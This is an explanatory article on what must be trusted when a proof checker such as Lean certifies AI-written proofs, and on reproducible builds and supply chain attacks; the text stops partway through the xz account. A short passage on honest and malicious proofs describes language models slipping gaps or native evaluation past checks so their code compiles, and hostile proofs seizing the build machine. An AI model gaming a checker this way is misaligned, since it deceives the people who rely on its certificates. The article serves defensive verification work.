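# Reproducible builds and the trusted base of AI verification tools

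## What has to be trusted when a computer reports that a safety property is proved?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or a design has a stated property, and having a computer check the proof. A program called a proof checker reads the proof in a formal language and accepts or rejects it step by step. Engineers use such tools on cryptographic code and access-control systems, and mathematicians use them on theorems. In 2026 AI models began to write proofs far longer than any person could read. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, that runs to 17 million lines. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had read the whole proof by then, so the certificate depended on programs and on the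 people who wrote, compiled and distributed them.

A claim that an AI system is safe can depend on the programs used to check its proof. Even if the proof is correct, the claim may fail because the proof describes a system slightly different from the one in use. The checker may also have accepted an invalid proof. Reproducible builds address part of this problem by letting outsiders confirm that a distributed program comes from its published source. It is hard to tell which part without a full list of the things that have to work.

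### Statements, proofs and kernels

A formal statement is a claim in a language exact enough for a program to process, with every term ultimately defined from a handful of axioms. A formal proof derives the statement from the axioms in steps that each apply a fixed rule. Writing one by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines, as Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. Both the Fermat proof and the Riemann proof are in Lean, the proof assistant (a program for writing and checking proofs) that mathematicians use most.

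A proof can take millions of elementary steps, so in Lean a person or an AI model calls tactics, small programs that search for a proof and record the steps they find. The result is a proof term, a complete record of the argument, which goes to the kernel, the small core of the proof checker. Lean's logic treats every statement as a type, as "whole number" is a type in programming, and every proof of that statement as an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel checks whether the object has the right type. A tactic with a bug may produce a bad term, but the kernel then rejects it, so bugs in tactics "do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole", according to Lean's manual.

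A small trusted program can check proofs found by an untrusted one because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. Similarly, factoring a 600-digit number may be beyond every computer on Earth, yet anyone who has the two factors can multiply them to check the answer, wherever they came from. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, compare proof terms to certificates in cryptography, which an untrusted party supplies and a simple program verifies. The search for a proof can therefore be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, which a patient expert could study in full. Nobody knows how to study a large language model that way, but this isn't necessary if the kernel works correctly.

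Whether 8,000 lines counts as small is disputed. Lawrence Paulson, who created the prover Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, that Lean and similar provers put far too much in the kernel. Provers such as HOL Light start from a few logical principles. Their developers then derive recursive functions and data structures from those principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has the rules for such data structures built in. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that in July 2026 a bug in that part of the kernel let it accept a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. One case would be weak evidence, but Paulson can also point to several bugs of similar origin in the prover Rocq, and the general point that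 code outside the kernel cannot break it is hard to dispute. Paulson's preferred design has drawbacks. It normally keeps no proof term, so a second program has nothing to check, and it relies on the compiler of the prover's own programming language to stop other code from fabricating theorems. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

### From source code to a trusted base

Programmers write source code, which is text that programmers can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run and that almost nobody reads. Most programs also have dependencies, which are other people's libraries and tools that the program calls or is built with. The build is the process that turns source code into the files that people run or distribute. Its outcome depends on the source, the compiler, the dependencies and many settings.

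People compare cryptographic hashes to find out whether two large files are the same. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the hash of a 61.6-gigabyte proof file, so that anyone who downloads it can confirm in minutes that it is the file Sutherland checked. A matching hash does not show that the proof in the file is correct. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled files of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, with the official copies, byte for byte. This mattered because Mathlib contains the formal definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and with a doctored copy of the library the same line of text could have stood for a different theorem.

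The trusted base of a guarantee, which security engineers call the "trusted computing base" or TCB, is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold and that nothing else checks. In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues reported proofs of security properties for the messaging software Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean's kernel checks. The proofs rely on specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions, about 26,000 lines in total, which no program can verify. People have to read those lines, and they also have to trust the kernel and everything the kernel depends on.

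A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A machine-checked proof can supply some of that evidence, but everything in the proof's trusted base needs other support, such as testing, review or a record of past performance. In some industries, standards govern how much support a tool must have.

### A controller with a limit

Take a controller for a pump. An AI model reads the sensors and proposes a command, and a short routine compares the proposal with a fixed limit L. If the proposal is above L, the routine sends L to the pump. Otherwise it sends the proposal. The engineers want to know that the controller never issues a command above L. With p for the proposal and c(p) for the command, the definition is

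c(p) = L if p > L, and c(p) = p otherwise,

and the statement to prove is that c(p) ≤ L for every p. There are two cases. If p > L, the command is L, and L ≤ L. If not, then p ≤ L, and the command is p itself. The argument makes no use of how the AI model arrives at p, which is the attraction of limits of this kind.

Suppose that a proof checker has accepted the proof. Before anyone may conclude that the pump is safe from excessive commands, each of these links has to hold:

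1. The statement has its intended meaning. L is in the right units, and c(p) is the quantity that actually reaches the pump.
2. The logic is sound, so that its rules do not permit a proof of something false.
3. The kernel's source code implements those rules without a mistake that matters.
4. The kernel's binary, the file that ran, does what the source code prescribes.
5. The kernel's libraries work, for instance the routines that manage memory and handle very large numbers.
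6. The compiler translated the kernel and the libraries correctly.
7. The operating system loaded the right program, gave it the right proof and passed on its verdict unaltered.
8. The hardware carried out the instructions as documented.
9. The controller as deployed behaves like the c(p) of the theorem. It has a compiler, libraries and hardware of its own, often different from the checker's.

Much of this follows an eight-point list that Mario Carneiro, one of the founders of Mathlib, posted in an online exchange, Rute and Carneiro (2023), *Lean's TCB for executable programs*. The list covers programs that are written in Lean, proved correct and then run. Lean translates such a program into C, and a C compiler translates the result into machine code, so users have to trust both compilers. They also have to trust that hand-written replacements for slow Lean functions agree with the originals.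 Carneiro thought that even infinite effort in software verification could remove only these replacements and the two compilers from the list, and would leave the hardware, the operating system, magnets on the hard drive and cosmic rays.

Of these links, the logic probably deserves the least worry. Earlier work had shown that Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly if ordinary set theory with an added assumption about very large infinite sets is. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) go further and prove that the two systems have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. If the pump's commands are whole numbers, the statement about c(p) belongs to that language. The kernel's source, by contrast, has failed in practice. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in 2026 of bugs found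 in Lean's kernel, other checkers for Lean and other proof assistants, and attributes it to AI models that had become very good at finding them.

A fault anywhere from the logic to the hardware under the checker removes a reason to believe the theorem, but it does not make the theorem false. The two-case argument above is correct whatever a checker reports. How much the fault matters depends on whether there are other reasons to believe the theorem. There are plenty for c(p), but there may be none for a proof of 6.5 million lines. By contrast, a fault in the deployed controller acts on the pump directly, however good the proof is.

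### Three failures, and what a build has to do with them

An honest bug in the source is a mistake made in good faith that anyone could in principle find by reading the code. In the Collatz episode, for example, Lean's kernel left out a check on certain parts of a definition and so accepted a proof of a falsehood. Everyone who compiled that version of the kernel got the same fault, and a more careful build would still have contained it. Build settings can limit the damage from some bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a variant of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, which stops the program when its memory has become corrupted, whereas the ordinary kernel might continue and give a wrong answer. Such a setting would not have helped with the missing check.

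A different failure occurs when a binary does not match its source, which reviewers cannot discover by reading the source. An intruder may have altered the build server, the compiler may have a bug, or somebody may have published a file from the wrong version. Several people can often detect the mismatch by repeating the build and comparing hashes, but not if they all use the same faulty compiler. The risk remains even when the source code is very good. Lean now comes with a kernel, con-leche, whose source includes a proof that it accepts nothing contradictory. De Moura still calls it "not bulletproof", because the compiler and the supporting code that went into its binary may have bugs.

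In the pump example, a mismatch between source and binary can occur in two places. A bad binary of the checker might accept a false proof, or the controller's binary might lack the comparison with L even though the source includes it and the proof about the source is correct. Chaudhuri and colleagues closed the second gap for Signal by proving their theorems about the machine code itself. This removes the compiler from the trusted base but adds the formal description of the processor.

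A proof can also be correct but prove the wrong statement, even when every program involved works perfectly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. The theorem is false if written for all natural numbers, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean will still accept it as a well-formed statement. That mistake is harmless because nobody can prove the result. The dangerous mistakes leave a statement that is true but weaker than the intended one. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the Lean code had passed could easily have assumed so.

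The statement c(p) ≤ L has the same problem. It permits a command of minus one million, which might run the pump backwards at full power. Suppose also that p is the ratio of two sensor readings and both are zero. Lean's library gives division by zero the value 0, a common convention that Freer and Subramanian list among the traps for people who write specifications. The theorem therefore covers this case, and in the proof the command is harmless. The proof is correct for real numbers, but an ordinary processor uses floating-point arithmetic, in which zero divided by zero gives a special value, "not a number". Any test of whether this value is greater than L returns false, so the routine would send it on to the pump.

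A build can make a correct statement wrong by bringing in an altered library that changes what its terms mean. Sutherland's comparison of the Mathlib files ruled this out, but no build can correct a statement that was wrong when its author wrote it.

Testing is the usual way to check that a running program matches its proved model. Amazon's access-control language Cedar has a 1,700-line Lean model and a 15,700-line production version written in Rust, and Freer and Subramanian report that 100 million tests run every night to check whether the two agree. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy 4,071 functions of the standard Python interpreter into Lean and test each copy against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone proved anything about it. The work produced 418 bug reports, but the theorems are about the copies. Any conclusion they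 support about the real interpreter is only as strong as the tests connecting the two, which cover only the inputs that somebody tried.

### Honest and malicious proofs

How much checking a proof needs depends on who or what produced it. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers call a proof attempt honest if its goal is a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes or the tactics behind it have bugs. They use "malicious" for code written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and they include AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

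Describing AI models as hostile may be too harsh. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. Freer and Subramanian take the middle view that a language model will find workarounds that make its code compile, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. For instance, it may leave a gap in the proof or use native evaluation, which replaces a check by the kernel with the output of compiled code. The motive hardly matters to the person checking the proof, because an unreviewed proof might contain anything and treating it as hostile takes some computing time.

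The developers describe four checks, each stricter than the one before, and for each they set out what it presupposes.

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Double check marks beside the theorem in the editor | Catches an unfinished proof of this theorem and honest bugs in tactics | The authors of all imported libraries are honest, have checked what their own statements mean and have added no unsound axioms |
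| A printout of the axioms behind the theorem | Catches gaps in imported theorems and home-made axioms | The authors of the libraries are honest |
| A fresh replay of the stored proofs through the kernel | Catches faults in the way Lean passes proofs to the kernel, and code that slips theorems past it | The authors are not "very cunningly malicious": they neither attack the user's computer nor change how Lean reads the statement |
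| The comparator tool, which matches the proof against a statement from a trusted source and can run several kernels | Catches proofs that set out to deceive, and bugs that some of the kernels have but not all | The trusted statement, everything it imports, and the sandbox (a sealed-off environment) in which the build runs |

The step from replaying the proofs to using the comparator is the largest because Lean runs any programs in a file while building it. A hostile proof can therefore take over the computer before any kernel has checked it, and replace the checker with one that no longer matches its source. After that, no verdict from the same computer can be trusted. The comparator confines the build to the sandbox, exports the proof as plain data and checks the data outside. The Lean and Mathlib communities likewise checked the Riemann proof using an export that could not run code.

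*Validating a Lean Proof* has changed as the threat has changed. In an older edition, the comparator used only the official kernel, and one assumption left after the strictest check was that this kernel was correct. The current edition, for version 4.37, replaces this with the assumption that no single bug affects all the checkers at once. The manual's examples of high-risk situations used to be proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes, and the developers have since added "unaligned AI".

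The current edition lists six assumptions that remain even after the strictest check. They concern the logic, the comparator's own code, the sandbox, bugs common to all the checkers, human error in the trusted statement, and correct use of the tool. The list omits the compiler that produced the checkers, the operating system, the hardware, and how the checkers reached the user. The edition distinguishes between honest and malicious proof writers, but it assumes throughout that the checker's supplier is honest. That assumption is sensible for most Lean users, but the five kernels that the developers list all arrive in one Lean toolchain, so someone who could tamper with that toolchain could tamper with all five.

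## What is a reproducible build, and how much software has one?

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source code, in the same environment and with the same instructions, gets bit-for-bit identical files. Most people download their software as binaries from a vendor, a Linux distribution or a package registry (an online collection of reusable components), and they usually cannot tell whether those binaries come from the source code that reviewers have read. If a proof checker's toolchain builds reproducibly, anyone who rebuilds it and compares the files could discover that someone tampered with the copy sent to users.

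Bitcoin and Tor Browser developers, who had unusual reasons to fear tampering, adopted reproducible builds early. In 2013 developers of Debian, a Linux distribution with tens of thousands of packages, began to apply the practice to a whole operating system. In their first mass rebuild, 24% of packages were reproducible. The figure is now about 96% under test conditions. Other ways of measuring give far lower rates, both for Debian and for other collections of software.

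### From a source version to a matching hash

Lamb and Zacchiroli, in *Reproducible Builds*, describe the procedure that Debian uses:

1. The distributor picks an exact version of the source and builds it. A record file lists that version, the version of every tool and library installed for the build, and the hashes of the finished files.
2. A rebuilder, an independent party who repeats builds and publishes whether the results match, installs the same versions on another machine, fetches the same source and follows the same instructions.
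3. The rebuilder hashes the new files and compares the hashes with the published ones.
4. If the hashes differ, somebody has to find out why. A program called diffoscope unpacks both files, layer by layer, and displays the differences in a form that people can read.

Debian also runs a harsher test. A server builds each package twice, changing more than 30 conditions between builds. For example, it sets the clock 18 months ahead, changes the machine's name and language, and reverses the order in which the disk lists its files. If the two builds are still identical, a build on a stranger's machine will probably match them too. The test shows whether a build is deterministic, but not whether the file that users download came from the published source, because the server doesn't compare its builds with that file.

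### Why the same source gives different files

Some mismatches arise because the build picks up information from its surroundings, such as the time or a folder name. Others arise because a build step is random or depends on which of several tasks finishes first.

| Cause | Example | Usual cure |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the build | A program displays the date on which someone compiled it | Leave the date out, or use the date of the last change to the source |
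| Folder names | Error messages contain the path to the developer's own folder | Compiler options that keep only the relative path |
| File order | The system lists files in no fixed order, and the build joins them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Locale (language and region settings) | Text encoding varies from one machine to another | Use one locale for every build |
| Archive details | A ZIP file stores the owner, permissions and modification time of each file | Write fixed values |
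| Parallel tasks and randomness | Results land in the file in order of completion | Sort the results and fix the random seeds |
| Unused memory | Gaps in a disk image contain whatever was in memory before | Fill the gaps with zeros |

Lamb and Zacchiroli call timestamps by far the biggest cause of mismatches. The Reproducible Builds project, which grew out of the Debian work, therefore defined a standard setting that lets a build give all its tools the same date. The setting works only in tools whose developers have added support for it. In *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) still found embedded dates in 13% of the 165,976 mismatched packages they analysed. Their four automatic tests, for dates and three other common causes, together explained only 19% of the cases. Many of the rest probably come from the main Haskell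 compiler, which does not produce the same machine code every time. In their latest snapshot, 70% of the mismatched packages were written in Haskell.

Digital signatures need separate treatment because a rebuilder doesn't have the developer's secret key, so can't produce the signed file. Android, for instance, installs only signed apps. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026) describes how F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, uses the developer's published signature in its comparison. The signature depends on a hash of the unsigned app, so if it is also valid for the rebuilt app, the two have the same contents.

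A project can also run every build inside a sealed environment that always has the same clock, folder and machine name, instead of fixing each cause of variation separately. Bitcoin and Tor started with this approach. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to fix the tools, because sealed environments slow builds down, limit which tools developers can use and mostly fail to remove randomness.

### What a match proves

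Suppose an engineer downloads the checker for the pump proof, and its hash matches the one that three rebuilders obtained from the published source. The engineer can conclude that the checker was built from that source with the toolchain the rebuilders used. If an intruder had altered it on the vendor's build server or download site, the hashes would differ, unless the intruder had also compromised the rebuilders. A match supports the fourth link listed for the pump, that the kernel's binary does what its source code prescribes, provided the compiler works.

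A match is not evidence that the source is good. The version of Lean's kernel that accepted a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture had a bug in its source, so a perfect rebuild would have accepted it too. A match is also not evidence that the toolchain is good, because a faulty or malicious compiler can give every rebuilder the same faulty binary. Rebuilders also have to start from the source that people review. Debian's rebuilders did not do this for the compression tool xz, and their comparison missed the attack on it.

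When Malka and colleagues rebuilt a package, they downloaded its compiler and libraries ready-made from the project's official store, so each match covers only that package and takes everything beneath it as given. Building everything from the bottom up is much harder, because a single failure can block thousands of packages. In one snapshot, a testing tool called DejaGnu failed to build, and 51,405 other packages depended on it. In 18 of the 29 snapshots, failures of this kind would have blocked 36% of packages on average. More than half of the blockages came from builds that succeeded on another try, so the problem is less severe than these figures suggest.

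### Who rebuilds, and who acts on the result

A reproducible build protects users only if someone repeats it. Lamb and Zacchiroli outline two arrangements. Users can accept the hashes that a few named parties publish, or they can accept the hash that most builders in a loose community report. With seven builders, an attacker would need to control at least four to win the vote. This assumes that the builders are independent. If all seven rent machines from one cloud company or download their compiler from one server, a single intrusion may compromise them all.

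The user's installer also has to act on the result of a rebuild. A rebuilder who reports a mismatch on a web page three days after a release helps only the people who read the page and have not yet installed the software. According to Malka and colleagues, automatic protection needs signed statements from each builder, stores of finished files, and package managers that refuse a file whose hash differs from the agreed one. They write that, with few exceptions, this infrastructure does not exist yet.

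F-Droid is a partial exception. For apps whose developers opt in, F-Droid builds the app itself, compares the result with the developer's own file and refuses to publish the app if they differ. Two separate parties have therefore produced matching builds before any user installs the app. F-Droid also runs a server that rebuilds apps after publication, including those that only F-Droid has built. Nanni and colleagues point out that this second check would add much more if somebody else ran it, as F-Droid intends, because an organisation cannot independently verify its own builds. At the time of their study, no independent organisation had set up such a server.

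### Two builds on one machine

The best-known comparison of registries is *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems* (2025). Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues drew 4,000 packages at random from each of six registries and built each from its latest source code with the standard command. They repeated the build on the same machine, changing one condition at a time, such as the clock, the time zone or the order of files. A package counted as reproducible only if none of the changes affected the result. They replaced packages that would not build, about 800 for each registry, so the reproducibility rates cover only software that builds.

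| Registry | Language | Reproducible without changes | After changes to settings or packaging tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | Rust | 100% | no change needed |
| npm | JavaScript | 100% | no change needed |
| PyPI | Python | 12.2% | 98% |
| Maven | Java | 2.1% | 92.6% |
| RubyGems | Ruby | 0% | 99.9% |

The sixth registry, Go's, refers users to the source code and has no package files to compare. All the programs that the researchers compiled from Go packages were reproducible.

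These rates mainly reflect the defaults of the packaging tools, rather than how careful the developers were. The tools for Cargo and npm write fixed values into every archive, while those for Maven and RubyGems wrote the current time unless a developer changed the setting. On PyPI, the 12% of packages that passed were those whose developers happened to use one of two packaging tools that write fixed values. Changing the defaults in a few tools can therefore make tens of thousands of packages reproducible. Maven's developers made such a change in a test version while the study was being prepared for publication, and RubyGems has since done the same.

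### Rebuilding what people download

Benedetti and colleagues chose not to compare their builds with the files in the registries. That comparison is harder because a rebuilder must first find out which source revision, tools and tool versions produced each published file. Debian and Nix build their packages on their own servers and keep records, whereas registries such as npm and PyPI accept files that developers have built anywhere.

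In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) call a published file verifiable if an outsider can recover this information from public sources and then produce an equivalent file. They wrote a program that attempts both steps and ran it on 34,005 packages from Cargo's registry, npm, PyPI and RubyGems. When the program built a package twice, the results were byte-identical in 93 to 100% of cases, depending on the registry, so randomness was rarely the obstacle. Matching the published file was much harder, even though they accepted files that differed only in archive details or in parts that never run, such as documentation.

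The program reached the comparison step for 50.9% of npm packages without a signed record of their origin, and 52.9% of those comparisons succeeded, so about 27% of these packages passed. npm had scored 100% in the test on one machine. The sample also excluded packages with no link to public source code, which made up between 15% and 42% of each registry. Across all four registries, for packages with and without signed records, between 25% and 80% of the sample passed.

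Solarin and colleagues examined 134 mismatches in detail. Most were caused by different versions of build tools, or by release scripts that had changed or generated files. A typical case is the Python package tidesurf. Its developers had built it with version 3.2.3 of a code generator but had not specified that version in the source, so the rebuild fetched version 3.2.6 and produced different files. A patient human rebuilder might have solved this case, so the researchers are right to call their rates lower bounds. The rates also depend heavily on the program doing the rebuilding. On 600 popular packages, the researchers' program verified 55%, while OSS Rebuild, Google's system for the same job, verified 26%.

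*No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) reports a stricter measurement for Python alone. Two automatic tools tried to build 10,449 releases of popular packages and succeeded with 68% and 57% of them. Of the files they built, 15.4% and 19.1% were byte-identical to those on PyPI. With rates this low, a mismatch is very weak evidence of tampering. An organisation that investigated every mismatch would investigate most of its software, and its engineers would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

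Dietrich and White address this with a program that removes differences with no effect on behaviour, such as comments and the version of the packaging tool, before comparing two files. It accepted 60% and 79% of the rebuilds whose source they had been able to confirm. This makes the remaining mismatches worth investigating, but it enlarges the trusted base by adding rules that a comparison of hashes doesn't need. If a rule discards a difference that does affect behaviour, a malicious change could pass as harmless, and the assurance that no rule does this rests on human review rather than proof.

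*AROMA+* (Keshani, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) took one random release of each of 479,915 Maven projects from an index of May 2023, and its tool recovered enough information to attempt a rebuild for 32% of them. Of the 600 rebuilds attempted, 12% reproduced every file compared and 39% reproduced some of the files. The rate for Maven as a whole is probably well below 12%, because the 600 were not a random sample. Two hundred came from a list of packages that volunteers had already rebuilt by hand, and another 300 had settings that indicated an attempt at reproducibility. None of the remaining 100, whose developers had made no such attempt, matched completely. Many near misses had only trivial differences, such as a different date inside an archive. The comparison ignored any published file that the rebuild had not produced, so it might have missed a file that an intruder had added.

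Debian's results also differed between the two kinds of test. In 2024, over 95% of its packages passed the test with varied conditions, but a separate effort to rebuild the packages on its download server matched only around 30%, as Benedetti and colleagues note. The 30% figure was an early result and should not be taken as Debian's current rate.

### Old releases

A safety case may have to remain valid for as long as the pump is in use, so it matters whether a build that matches now will still match in ten years. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible, some of them from 2018. They succeeded with 83.7%, and 94% of those still matched, so about 79% of the original matches could be repeated. (The rate for all apps would be lower, because over 16,000 other versions had already failed F-Droid's test.) Most of the failures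 were caused by missing code rather than randomness. In 76% of them a library had disappeared from the site that hosted it, and in 10% the app's own source code was gone.

Nix, a package manager whose collection Nixpkgs has over 100,000 packages, avoids most of this decay. It builds each package in a sandbox that contains only the tools and libraries named in the package's recipe, and its official store keeps copies of them. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 2017 to 2023 and found that between 69% and 91% were identical to the originals, and that the rate rose over time. Their 2026 study compared 1.32 million new builds, from 29 snapshots, with the binaries that the project's servers had produced at the time. As few as 35% matched in the snapshots from 2015, compared with 93% in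 2024. Nearly everything could still be built.

The comparison with F-Droid suggests that archives keep old software buildable but do not make it reproducible. Nix already had its sandbox and store in 2015, so the rise in reproducibility since then probably came from thousands of repairs to compilers and packaging tools, many by people working on other distributions.

Python packages appear in several of these studies, and their rates show how much depends on what is compared with what.

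| Study | Comparison | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Benedetti and colleagues | Two builds of a random package on one machine | 12.2% |
| The same, with repaired packaging tools | Two builds of a random package on one machine | 98% |
| Dietrich and White | A rebuild and the file on PyPI, byte for byte, popular packages without compiled parts | 15.4% or 19.1% of completed rebuilds |
| Solarin and colleagues | A rebuild and the file on PyPI, some differences allowed, packages without signed records | 64.6% of completed rebuilds |
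| Malka and colleagues | A rebuild and Nixpkgs's own earlier binary | about 96% in October 2020 |

The language is the same in all these cases, but Nixpkgs does well because one project chooses the tools, records them and builds everything itself. Even so, the reproducible share of its Python packages had fallen from 96% to 6% in the previous snapshot, after an update to Python's standard installer, and recovered only after a repair. The rate also depends on which releases are counted. Of all the releases that Dietrich and White attempted, only 10 to 11% matched byte for byte.

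### The cost

Many engineers think that reproducible builds are not worth the trouble. In interviews that Malka and colleagues cite, 24 experts described heavy workloads, little support from their organisations and upstream developers who were hard to work with. The interviewers concluded that much of the industry considers the goal out of reach. The work can be tedious. Debian's progress took a decade of small patches, hundreds a year, each to a different package. Fixes can also slow compilation. Haskell's compiler has had an option for deterministic output since version 9.12.1, but it is off by default because it makes compilation slightly slower.

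Malka and colleagues argue that Nixpkgs shows reproducible builds can scale. It is the largest general-purpose collection of its kind, and the share of its packages that build reproducibly rose while the collection grew about sevenfold. Rebuilding also takes little machine time. Their 1.32 million builds took 21,480 hours, or about a minute each. Go's developers removed ten sources of variation from their toolchain, and since 2023 it has built identically on every kind of machine. Andrew Ayer has independently rebuilt more than 2,600 of its releases and found no mismatch. Lamb and Zacchiroli add that better software partly makes up for the effort, because systematic rebuilding also exposes packages that no longer build or that will stop building on a certain date.

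I would not call the objection refuted in every form, because the costs do not end once a collection reaches 93%.

Only 74% of new packages in Nixpkgs are reproducible when they are added, so someone has to keep repairing the rest. Old releases also stop building without archives, which someone has to pay for. This objection is weakest where one team controls both the compiler and the packaging, as Go's does, and strongest for registries full of abandoned packages. A proof checker with one active team and few dependencies is much closer to Go's situation.

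### AI libraries and GPU software

AI developers work mostly in Python and get much of their software from PyPI, so the low rates for PyPI are a bad sign for AI systems. Those rates, 15% and 19%, cover only packages without compiled parts, which ought to be the easiest to reproduce. Dietrich and White removed all 1,731 releases with compiled parts from their sample of 12,180 because neither of their tools builds such releases. The rates therefore don't cover software like PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running neural networks, which combines Python with compiled C++ code and code for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for computing on graphics processors (GPUs).

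Two studies of PyPI packages differ on how much compiled code affects reproducibility, but their results are compatible because they tested different things. Benedetti and colleagues built 4,000 packages containing compiled code twice, with the same machine and compiler, and found 98.4% reproducible with repaired tools, almost the same as for packages without compiled code. Solarin and colleagues compared rebuilt packages with the published files and found that those with compiled parts matched far less often than pure Python ones. Anyone rebuilding a published file has to guess the compiler, its version and its settings. If the developers of an AI library recorded these, outsiders could probably match much more of it. The compiled parts in Benedetti's sample may also have been small, so that result might not carry over to a library the size of PyTorch.

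The automatic tools can fail even on AI packages written purely in Python. LiteLLM, for example, gives programs a common interface to many language models. One of Dietrich and White's tools failed on a release of LiteLLM because it did not support the package's build system, and the other failed on a later test release because it could not obtain the required build tool. Neither tool could confirm where the published files came from, though neither failure suggests that anything is wrong with LiteLLM.

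Outsiders cannot use this method on closed software. Nvidia distributes many of its CUDA libraries and parts of its GPU drivers only as binaries. Users can compare hashes to confirm that they all received the same file, but they cannot repeat the build without the source. Nvidia could repeat it internally, but its customers would have to trust Nvidia's report of the result.

How much this matters depends on the safety argument. In the pump example, a corrupted GPU library could cause absurd proposals, but the limit would still hold as long as the routine that enforces it runs where the library cannot interfere with it. If the argument instead relies on the model behaving well, the trusted base includes the AI library, the CUDA libraries and the driver, and independent rebuilds cannot remove the closed parts from it.

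## Would rebuilding have exposed the supply chain attacks that have happened?

A supply chain attack reaches users through the software, tools or services they depend on. An independent rebuild can expose the attack only if the malicious code entered between the source the rebuilder starts from and the file users install.

Solarin and colleagues divide attacks on package registries into two kinds. In a build compromise, the attacker subverts the tools or scripts that produce the file. In a publishing compromise, the attacker obtains a developer's credentials and uploads a bad file directly. They write that the published file differed from the reviewed source in recent npm and PyPI incidents of both kinds, so a rebuild should have exposed them. Most of the incidents below fit this description. The main exception is xz, where the attacker was a maintainer and tampered with the source archive.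 Even where the files differed, somebody would have had to compare them in time.

### Attacks on the build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, installed a program on SolarWinds's build server. Whenever a build of Orion started, this program replaced a source file with one containing a backdoor, and it restored the original afterwards, so the source that SolarWinds's developers read did not contain the backdoor. From March 2020, SolarWinds signed the altered version of Orion and sent it out as a regular update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The security firm FireEye found the backdoor that December while investigating a break-in on its own network.

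Building Orion from the same source on a clean machine would have produced a different file from the one SolarWinds shipped. But Orion's source is not public, so only SolarWinds could have made the comparison. Customers could check the signature, but it was valid and showed only that the file came from SolarWinds. The company has since begun to build its software in several separate environments and compare the results.

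Open-source projects have had similar attacks. In December 2024, an attacker got four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for computer vision, onto PyPI. Dietrich and White describe the added code as a cryptominer, which uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two waves. In the first, the attacker tampered with the build service's cache, which keeps files between builds to save time, and the project's normal release process built the malicious code into the package. In the second, the attacker uploaded two more versions with an old PyPI token that the developers had never revoked. PyPI's staff could tell the waves apart because only the versions in the first had signed records from the project's release process.

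On 11 May 2026, an attacker used the same kind of cache attack on a larger scale against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, one of which has over 12 million downloads a week. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for signed build records, the attacker used a proposed code change from outside TanStack to poison a cache that the release process later reused. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* counts 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. All of them had valid build records naming the correct repository. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that an outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 to 26 minutes. The maintainers marked the versions as bad within the hour, and npm removed the files later that evening.

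In both cache attacks, a rebuild that started with an empty cache would have differed from the published file. If the rebuilder had reused the project's cache, the malicious code would have gone into the second build too.

### The xz backdoor

Linux distributions use the compression program xz to unpack source code. Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions to xz, used other false identities to press its maintainer to accept help, and gained the right to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that let its owner run commands on affected machines through ssh, the standard program for remote logins. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered it about five weeks after the release of 5.6.0, while investigating why ssh had become half a second slower on several Debian machines.

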